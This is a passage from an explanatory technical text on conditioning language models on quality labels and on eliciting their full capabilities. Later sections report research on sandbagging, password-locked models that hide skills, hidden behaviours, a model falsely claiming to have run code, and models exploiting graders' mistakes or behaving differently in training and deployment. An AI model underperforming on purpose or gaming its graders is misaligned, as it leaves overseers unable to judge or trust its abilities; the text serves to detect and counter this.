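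Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied hindsight relabelling to reasoning questions with known answers. The model is first instructed to answer correctly. If its answer is wrong, the program replaces the instruction with one that asks for a wrong answer, so that the recorded answer fulfils it. The model then trains on both the correct and the relabelled examples, and the cycle repeats.

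A model trained this way might ignore the instruction, so the researchers added a term to the loss. For answer $o_i$, with its question $q_i$ and instruction $p_i$, this term is

$$-\log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)},$$

where the sum runs over all the examples in the batch. The term is small when the answer is much more likely with its own question and instruction than with the others. It doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the questions differ too, and the model can reduce the term just by matching answers to questions.

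The table shows average accuracy on 12 tasks, based on results from Zhang and colleagues. The last column leaves out two puzzles that involve tracking five or seven objects as people swap them.

| Training | All 12 tasks | Without the two puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitating only the model's correct answers | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 67.7 | 70.8 |
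| Training on the answer key | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hindsight relabelling beat imitation of the correct answers, but more than half of its lead came from the two puzzles. With the puzzles excluded, training on the answer key beat both methods. Hindsight relabelling was also sensitive to its settings. On one logic task, removing *label smoothing*, which stops a model from becoming too certain of its training answers, lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

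Zhang and colleagues trained with two quality levels but report no results for requests for wrong answers. They suggest that a label could instead specify an answer's percentile in the training data, but they didn't test this.

### Several scores at once

SteerLM, another method from 2023, replaces the single grade with a list of attributes. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a model learns to predict people's scores for each attribute and then scores a larger set of answers. A language model trains on those answers with the scores in its input. *HelpSteer* trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 this way, using nine attributes scored from 0 to 4.

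The usual request was 4 for the desirable attributes and 0 for creativity, humour and toxicity. The researchers also requested other values to show that a user could steer the model. Setting each attribute separately is more flexible than choosing between good and bad, but the possible requests are much harder to cover with training data. Nine attributes with five whole-number values each allow almost two million combinations. Most of these won't appear in any training set, so a user who asks for an unusual combination relies on the model to interpolate.

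*HelpSteer2* (2024) noted that nothing in the original method's training explicitly makes the model's answers have the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage to correct this. The model writes several answers, and training moves its probability of writing each one closer to a target. The targets come from the reweighting formula, with a scoring model estimating how likely each answer is to have the requested scores. Suppose the language model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the scoring model gives the first a 60% chance of having the requested scores and the second 20%. The target probabilities are then 75% and 25%. The added stage makes answers follow the request more closely according to the scoring model, so that model's mistakes carry over to the answers.

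Later projects have compared their methods with SteerLM. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) conditions a model on written comments instead of scores. In its tests, a version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, while the model trained on comments from GPT-3.5 stayed close to the starting model. That version of SteerLM differed from the original in several ways, including the source of its training answers, so the result may not apply to the original.

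*Steerable by Design* (2026) moves further away from grades of reply quality by letting users request a concept instead. It trains a model, Mancelle-3B, on signals extracted from each reply, and users steer the model with a signal computed from examples or a description of the concept they want. One baseline is another model trained on about 361,000 conversations with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels. Other systems still use quality labels, such as the "positive advantage" text that Physical Intelligence gives its robots.

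### Requesting a rating in chess

Grading text is difficult, but chess offers an independent measure of quality, because a model can play against opponents of known strength. On the standard rating scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

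A researcher could put the players' ratings before each recorded game, train a model to predict the moves, and then request a rating of 1500. The model's actual rating after playing a few hundred games would show how closely it matches the requested one. Like the player averages described earlier, a rating is a label that evens out luck.

A simpler approach is to train a separate model for each level, so that the user chooses a level by choosing a model. Each Maia chess program, for example, imitates human players in a narrow rating band, such as 1100–1200 or 1900–2000.

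A model that imitates weak players can play much better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers gave the models no ratings, so the experiment did not test quality requests, but each limit roughly capped the quality of the examples.

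The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which they had first rated on Lichess. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the figure for the first is about 1450 elsewhere in the study. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed its limit.

This happened only when the researchers ran the models at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves in proportion to the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position, weak players find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of three blunders equally often. An accurate imitator at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which in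 the usual method squares the probabilities and rescales them, this rises to 87%, and near 0 it approaches 100%.

Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the players, in which individual mistakes cancel out. They prove that, if every player contributes equally to the data in each situation, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't do better on average than the best player. Low temperature helps only if the players make different mistakes, because when most of them make the same mistake, it becomes the model's most likely move. In common positions, moves varied less in the 1500 dataset than in the other two, which may be why the model trained on it gained less.

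The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The measured ratings may reflect more than chess skill, since the models wrote their moves as text and lost the game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

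A rating-conditioned model used as a practice opponent may play several hundred points above a requested rating of 1000 if it always takes its likeliest move. This could happen even with perfect training, because the model no longer chooses moves with the same frequencies as the recorded players. Researchers should therefore measure how closely play matches the requested rating at the temperature users will get. A temperature near 1 should suit intermediate requests better, while a low one may suit a request for the best play.

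### Requesting a level by prompt alone

A user can also ask a language model in plain words for a level of quality, even if the model was not trained on graded examples. For instance, the user might ask it to answer 60% of a set of questions correctly, or to answer like an average student. The model then has to rely on its other training to connect the request to a level of performance.

Asking a language model for higher-quality output can fail, as it did when Liu and colleagues asked an RLHF model for better summaries. Current models follow instructions far better than those from 2023, so the result may not apply to them.

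A researcher can test such requests by comparing the requested accuracy with the achieved accuracy, as for any other tracking curve. To hit an exact figure, the model needs to know how often it is mistaken. Suppose it would normally answer 90 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the request is for 60. If it gives its best answer to 60 questions and deliberately misses the other 40, it gets only about 55 right, because 10% of its best answers are wrong. If each question comes in a separate conversation, the model also can't keep count and has to decide at random which ones to miss.

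Requests for low scores are hard to meet on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing still gets 25% of four-option questions right on average. To score close to 0%, a model must identify the right answers and avoid them.

A model can get the same total score as a student without imitating the student well. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and middling students get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, for 60% overall. A model that misses questions at random might get 60% of each kind right and end up with the same total, but it wouldn't help a teacher find out which questions students will struggle with. Researchers should compare accuracy question by question and check whether the model chooses the same wrong answers as students do.

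### What a top grade selects

Asking a model for the top grade elicits the kind of answer the grader rated highly, whatever the reason. Graders of text have preferences, just as the grader in the earlier example favored flashy moves.

Suppose a company's questions are so difficult that only 10% of the recorded answers are correct, and half of all answers sound confident. The graders can't always check the facts, so they often reward confidence. The table applies the reweighting formula to this example.

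| Answer | Share of the data | Chance of the top grade | Share under a request for the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| Correct and hesitant | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong and confident | 45% | 40% | 73% |
| Wrong and hesitant | 45% | 5% | 9% |

The request raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 18%, but it also raises the share of confident wrong answers from 45% to 73%. The chance of a top grade rises from 25% to 39%, so anyone who looked only at the grades would think the request had clearly worked. If the model writes new answers under this request and trains on them in the same way, 94% of the next answers will sound confident and only 24% will be correct.

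Length can have the same effect. In the summary experiment, Liu and colleagues asked raters to judge each summary's accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post. Their model led RLHF by 20 percentage points on coverage but only 7 on accuracy. They also printed four pairs of summaries by the model before and after training. The trained model's summary was longer in three pairs, and more than twice as long in two of those. Four examples are too few to establish a trend, and a longer summary may deserve a better coverage score, but the comparison would be worth repeating with summaries of equal length.

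An automatic grader can have simpler flaws. For the code models, Korbak and colleagues counted style violations per character. This score doesn't depend on whether a program works, and extra characters without violations improve it. The label measured only tidiness, so the request for "good" code selected tidy code. In a separate test on programming problems, the labelled model did worse than one with ordinary pretraining.

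The same scorers labeled the training data and judged the results, so the fall in toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011 partly measures how well the model learned to produce text that the scorer rates as harmless. If the scorer rates polite insults as harmless, the model can produce them and still get an excellent score. The fall is probably too large for such errors to explain all of it, but we can't tell from these scores how much they explain.

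Lu and colleagues had the same problem with Quark, so they also asked people to compare the texts. Raters called Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, confirming the improvement. When they compared Quark with PPO on the main set of prompts, they called each model's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although Quark had the better automatic score. On a second set of prompts, for creative writing, they favoured Quark over PPO by 15% to 8%.

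A researcher can look for these effects by requesting several grades and measuring properties that the grade shouldn't depend on, such as length or the number of confident phrases. If these properties rise steadily with the requested grade while an independent measure of quality stays flat, the label mostly reflects the grader's taste. Giving length its own label may help, since the user can then request the top grade at a moderate length. In the reasoning tasks, using an answer key removes most of the influence of the grader's taste, but a model can still earn the "correct" label with bad reasoning that happens to reach the right option.

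## Whether the highest request shows what a model can do

Suppose a developer gives a return-conditioned language model 100 maths problems, requests correct answers, and finds that it solves 55. It is tempting to conclude that the model can solve at most 55. But the score is only a lower bound, and getting from "at least 55" to "at most 55" takes five assumptions:

- The model responds to the label. The Decision Transformer trained on recordings of Ant hardly did, so its score at the top request was just its usual score.
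- The top label stands for the best work. The kitchen tasks showed how much a badly chosen label can lower a score.
- Acting like the attempts that earned the top label is as good as trying to earn it. This failed with the two levers.
- The network can produce what the request selects, and the developer runs it well. The chess models that outplayed their training examples did so only at a low temperature.
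- No other method would get more out of the model.

The developer can test the first four, at least roughly, by varying the request, the label and how the model is run. The last is about methods the developer hasn't tried, so the score of 55 isn't evidence for it.

### Three ceilings

A model that responds to its label can still stop improving because the graded data contain nothing better, the network can't compute anything better, or the grader can't recognise anything better.

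The ceiling in the data is the easiest to find because the developer can look up the best recorded level. However, stitching can sometimes take a model past that level.

The amount of calculation the network can do for each token limits its capability. It may have been trained on thousands of correct proofs and still be unable to find one for a new theorem. Making the network larger can increase its capability, and so can letting it write out its intermediate steps.

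The limit set by the grader is harder to notice. A grader who can't tell a valid proof from one with a subtle gap gives both the top grade, so requesting the top grade produces a mixture of the two. Even if the model could write a valid proof every time, the developer would have no label for requesting one. Redwood Research also warns that when a model's work is too good for people to judge, training on their grades may teach it to exploit their mistakes.

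In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get past this ceiling by describing the grader in the model's input and then requesting a stricter grader than any in training. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward was deliberately flawed. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing. The value of $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, and the input stated how suggestible the grader was. The researchers then requested a grader with a suggestibility of zero.

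Accuracy averaged 73.8% over nine training runs, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels and 48.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The shuffled labels added the same kind of text to the prompt, so the improvement depended on the labels being correct. However, three of the nine runs failed, and those models still tended to agree, as the original model did. The request also extrapolated less than it seems to, because the training reward already favoured honest answers whenever $s$ was below 1. A model of this size can presumably add single digits almost perfectly, so 73.8% is probably well below its capability.

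In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political texts written from four slanted viewpoints, with each text's viewpoint labeled in the prompt, and then requested "unbiased" text. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But the original model reached 82.0% with the same request before this training, so treating 64.8% as a limit would have underestimated what it could do.

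### What a perfect fit to "correct" would do

For problems with an answer key, the theory of return conditioning is surprisingly optimistic. Write $\beta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the recorded behaviour gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. The same answer always gets the same grade, so the reweighting formula becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \beta(y \mid x)\,/\,P(\text{correct} \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

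Given the highest request, a perfectly fitted model always solves a problem if the data contain a correct answer to it, even if that is only one recorded answer in a million. The two-lever problem doesn't arise here, because a wrong answer can't earn the good label by luck, as a bad choice of lever could.

This conclusion proves too much. If the data came from someone typing random characters, a minute share of it would be valid proofs of unproved theorems, and a perfect fit to endless data of this kind would write those proofs on request. No real training run could produce such a network. The difficulty becomes clear when we write the same formula for one token at a time:

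$$\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}, \text{correct}) = \beta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{text so far}, \text{token})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

To follow this rule, the network has to estimate accurately how each possible next token changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. On a hard problem, that may be about as difficult as solving it.

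A real network learns whatever signs of correctness it can detect. Suppose 30% of the recorded answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but only 30% of the wrong ones include a line checking the result. If the network can detect no other sign of correctness, it will include a check in 60% of its answers when asked for correct ones, compared with 39% of the recorded answers. Recorded answers with a check are correct 46% of the time, and those without one 20% of the time. If these rates hold for the new answers, accuracy rises from 30% to 36%. If the network writes lines that look like checks without checking the result, accuracy stays at 30%.

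An experiment on reinforcement learning suggests how much such signs can contribute. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model of 4 billion parameters with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 problems from AIME, an American competition, in one attempt, and the trained version solved 19.3%. The trained version consistently opened with "Alright" and used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

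Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the rest. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the rest only by using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, about 4% of the text. This mixture scored 18.4%. Opening with "Alright", a feature of the trained model's style, therefore helped by itself, but most of the improvement came from particular choices later in the answer.

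### 42, 60 and 80

Suppose that, of the 100 maths problems discussed earlier, the model always solves 40, solves each of another 20 one time in ten, and never solves the remaining 40. Suppose also that some other kind of training would enable it to solve half of the 40 it never solves.

| Problems | Solved by default | Solved with ideal conditioning | Solved after other training |
|---|---|---|---|
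| 40 that it always solves | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 that it solves one time in ten | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 that other training would unlock | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 that no available method unlocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 60 | 80 |

The default accuracy is 42%. If the graded data come from the model's own answers, ideal conditioning on "correct" reaches 60%, because the model then reliably answers every question it sometimes gets right. The capability is 80% if the stated methods include the other training, and 60% if they don't. A real request would probably score between 42% and 60%, so the developer's score of 55% could come from a model with a capability of 80%.

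Ideal conditioning is also harder to approach than the table suggests. With ten recorded attempts per problem, about 7 of the 20 problems in the second row have no recorded success. The label adds little to what the model can learn about the other 80 problems, because all attempts at the first 40 are correct and all attempts at the last 40 are wrong, so the label depends only on the problem. That leaves 200 of the 1,000 attempts where the label can separate good answers from bad ones, and only about 20 of those are correct.

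Repeated attempts are a useful comparison because they require no training. If the unconditioned model tries each problem ten times and any correct answer is picked out using an answer key, it solves about 53 problems. With 50 attempts, it solves almost 60. If the conditioned model solves only 55, it is failing some problems that the unconditioned model occasionally solves. This comparison requires a way to check answers, though, and a user without an answer key couldn't tell which of the 50 answers to trust.

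A model can solve far more problems in several attempts than in one. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 30% of the AIME problems in at least one of 16 attempts, three times its rate for a single attempt. The best method depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, the trained model did slightly better than the mixture of the two models, but with 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

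*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a counterpart to the third row of the table. It sorts problems by how many attempts a model needed, up to 256. As with the failed robot attempts, GRPO can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. Return conditioning has a similar difficulty, because every attempt is labeled "wrong".

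In each round of training, Cai and colleagues chose 10 problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it hadn't solved in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then used reinforcement learning on a larger set. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three test sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

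Some of these successes may be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would get the right answer at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time. "Never solves" is also only an estimate, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will usually fail all 256.

### Testing elicitation on a skill that someone has hidden

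To find out how well an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose capability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created such models by training each one to imitate strong answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. They could measure the model's full skill with the password, then see how much of that skill a method recovered without it.

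A password-locked model is much like a return-conditioned model with two performance levels, where the request for the higher level is secret. A user who doesn't know that request would see only the lower level, even after trying every request they do know.

The researchers tested four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Putting worked examples in the prompt, without any training, didn't help.

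Poor demonstrations were less effective, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their own full level. On the task of explaining mistakes, even the reference explanations left a large gap, which closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose answers the locked model had learned to imitate. A demonstration therefore needs to be both good and close to how the locked model itself would do the task.

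Human demonstrations can fail for the same reason. Redwood Research gives an example from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent that had to imitate the humans might give up a strategy that suits it better.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can check answers but can't demonstrate good ones. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems per round and then trained on the best 64 answers, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks, as long as the weak answers sometimes succeeded. It worked less well on maths when the weak model was very bad at maths, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens by default. Roger and Greenblatt explain in their summary that reinforcement learning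 only changes the probability of behaviour that the model has already tried.

These models may be easier to unlock than natural ones because they had trained directly on strong answers. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many demonstrations. The comparison didn't include a return-conditioned model, so the results don't rank return conditioning against the other methods. But they show that a model can perform poorly under every request its user knows, then perform well after training on one example.

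### Elicitation with weak supervisors

Good demonstrations may not exist if the model is better at the task than its supervisors. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests whether weaker supervisors can stop a model from *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The researchers trained a capable model to sandbag on competition maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore its performance using only weaker models as supervisors.

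When the supervisor was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its demonstrations recovered nearly the full performance. When it was much weaker, fine-tuning alone was not enough, but reinforcement learning afterwards closed the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations almost always led the model to exploit the weak grading instead of improving. The researchers think that even poor demonstrations break the sandbagging habit, so that reinforcement learning can then bring out the full performance.

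The combination worked only if the model couldn't distinguish training from deployment. If it could, it might perform well in training and sandbag again in deployment. A high training score would still be a valid lower bound on its capability, but a poor predictor of its performance in deployment.

A developer could try the same sequence with return labels. They would add weak demonstrations to the graded data, train the model, and then collect and grade new attempts as Quark does. Neither study tested this.

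### Grades from a model that underperforms

Return conditioning is particularly vulnerable to underperformance if the graded attempts all come from the model under test. Suppose a model could score 85 on a task but deliberately keeps its scores spread evenly between 30 and 50. The developer ranks its attempts, trains it on the ranks and requests the top tenth. The attempts in that group average 49, and so will the attempts the model makes in response to the request. Accurate grades don't prevent this, because the model underperformed on every attempt being ranked.

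The developer can't tell from the tracking curve whether the model could score above the highest level requested. If the developer uses scores instead of ranks and requests levels from 30 to 50, the results could match every request. The curve would then level off at 50, as it would for a model that can do no better.

A model that imitates average human writing, or that avoids a subject because of its safety training, will also produce attempts below its best, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

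A developer can add attempts by people or other models so that the data contain higher levels of performance. But the model may then learn to associate high labels with the other source's style, which can mislead the developer. Comparing the model with others of similar size and training also helps. Redwood Research suggests looking for scores below the usual trend, or for a model that fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. This evidence is weaker for unusual tasks, where nobody knows what to expect.

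### Teaching a skill instead of revealing it

If training raises a score from 55 to 80, the original model may already have had the skill, or the training may have taught it. In the second case, 80 overstates what the original model could do. This matters because someone with little data and computing power could bring out an existing skill but might not be able to teach a new one.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. They say a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task well. A reasonable prompt can't itself provide the skill. They would allow a prompt that asks the model to translate French words like a professional, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary could teach the model the translations.

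Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from training. Before each example, they record the model's loss on the correct answer, in bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits. They add up these losses over the first pass through the data and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

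$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \times L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, $\theta^{*}$ is the finished model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing on a four-option test, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. One stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops to 0.2, so its total loss above the final level is $5 \times 1.8 = 9$ bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its total is about $1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900$ bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second learned a hundred times as much from the data. The first probably only needed to find out which of its existing skills to use.

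*Bits That Count* (2026) found that bringing out existing knowledge in real models took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from a single example. A related project, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the number of parameters that training could change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

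If a model needs little information to learn a task, that is good evidence, but not proof, that it already had the skill, since a short rule can be new to a model and still take few bits to learn. The measure also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons need to use the same one. Much of what a model learns early on may be the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself, without the standard wording around it.

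### Controls that help to separate the two

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) provide a good template for such controls in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, although they studied hidden behaviours rather than skills. They built five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a bad habit that appeared only under certain instructions, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, and the other lacked the habit. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two.

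The researchers then trained both models on open examples of the habit, updating only 5% of the parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden habit showed it more strongly. The fraction mattered because updating too many parameters made the two models behave alike, and updating too few had no effect on either.

They also compared different behaviours in one publicly available model, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. For this behaviour, updating 5% of a small set of added parameters produced 64% of the effect of updating them all. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it produced none. Kane and colleagues caution that they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method may also work less well for skills, because a model that can't prove a theorem may need to learn a great deal to do so, while most models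 can already write an angry sentence even if they never have.

A developer could adapt these controls, and some of the others above, to test a skill.

| Control | Result that suggests revealing | Result that suggests teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same training to a similar model that lacks the skill. | The original model needs far fewer examples. | Both models improve at about the same rate. |
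| Train the original model on an equally difficult skill that it lacks. | The new skill takes much more training. | Both skills take about the same amount. |
| Train on answers with the right format but the wrong content. | The score still rises. | The score doesn't rise, although this can also happen with an existing skill. |
| Train on one kind of problem and test on others. | The improvement carries over. | The improvement is limited to the kind in training. |

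The controls require the developer to be confident that a model lacks a particular skill, which is hard to establish for the same reasons that the original question is hard to answer. No single control is decisive. In the password-locked experiments, for instance, training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. Those answers can hardly have taught the strong model much, so the increase suggests that training revealed a skill the model already had, but it was far too small to show the full extent of that skill.

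### What to report

A developer who publishes a score from the top request should state:

- where the labels came from, including who or what assigned them, what earned a high grade, and whether the graded attempts came from the model under test
- the best recorded level, and how many examples have the top label
- the tracking curve, with requests above the best recorded level marked separately
- the results of other methods on the same problems, such as default prompting, repeated attempts, imitation of the best answers, fine-tuning on a few demonstrations and reinforcement learning, with the amount of data each one used
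- whether the score is a lower or an upper bound, on average or best performance, and for which model and set of methods

To claim an upper bound on what a model can do, a developer needs an argument as well as a score. For misuse, the argument is the earlier one, that the testers do at least as well as the attackers. For what the model might do by itself in deployment, Redwood Research gives a longer argument that any underperformance in the test would also have appeared in training, where the training signal would have penalised it and training would then have removed it. In either case, the developer has to repeat the tests when elicitation methods improve.

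For the 100 maths problems, the developer might report that the model solved 55 when asked for correct answers, using ten of its own attempts per problem, labelled from an answer key. With default prompting, it solved 42 in one attempt and about 60 in 50 attempts with a checker. If fine-tuning on 20 worked solutions then raised the one-attempt score to 71, the developer could claim 71 as a lower bound for methods that include this training. Controls would be needed to tell whether the original model already had the skill to solve those 71, and none of these scores would support an upper bound.
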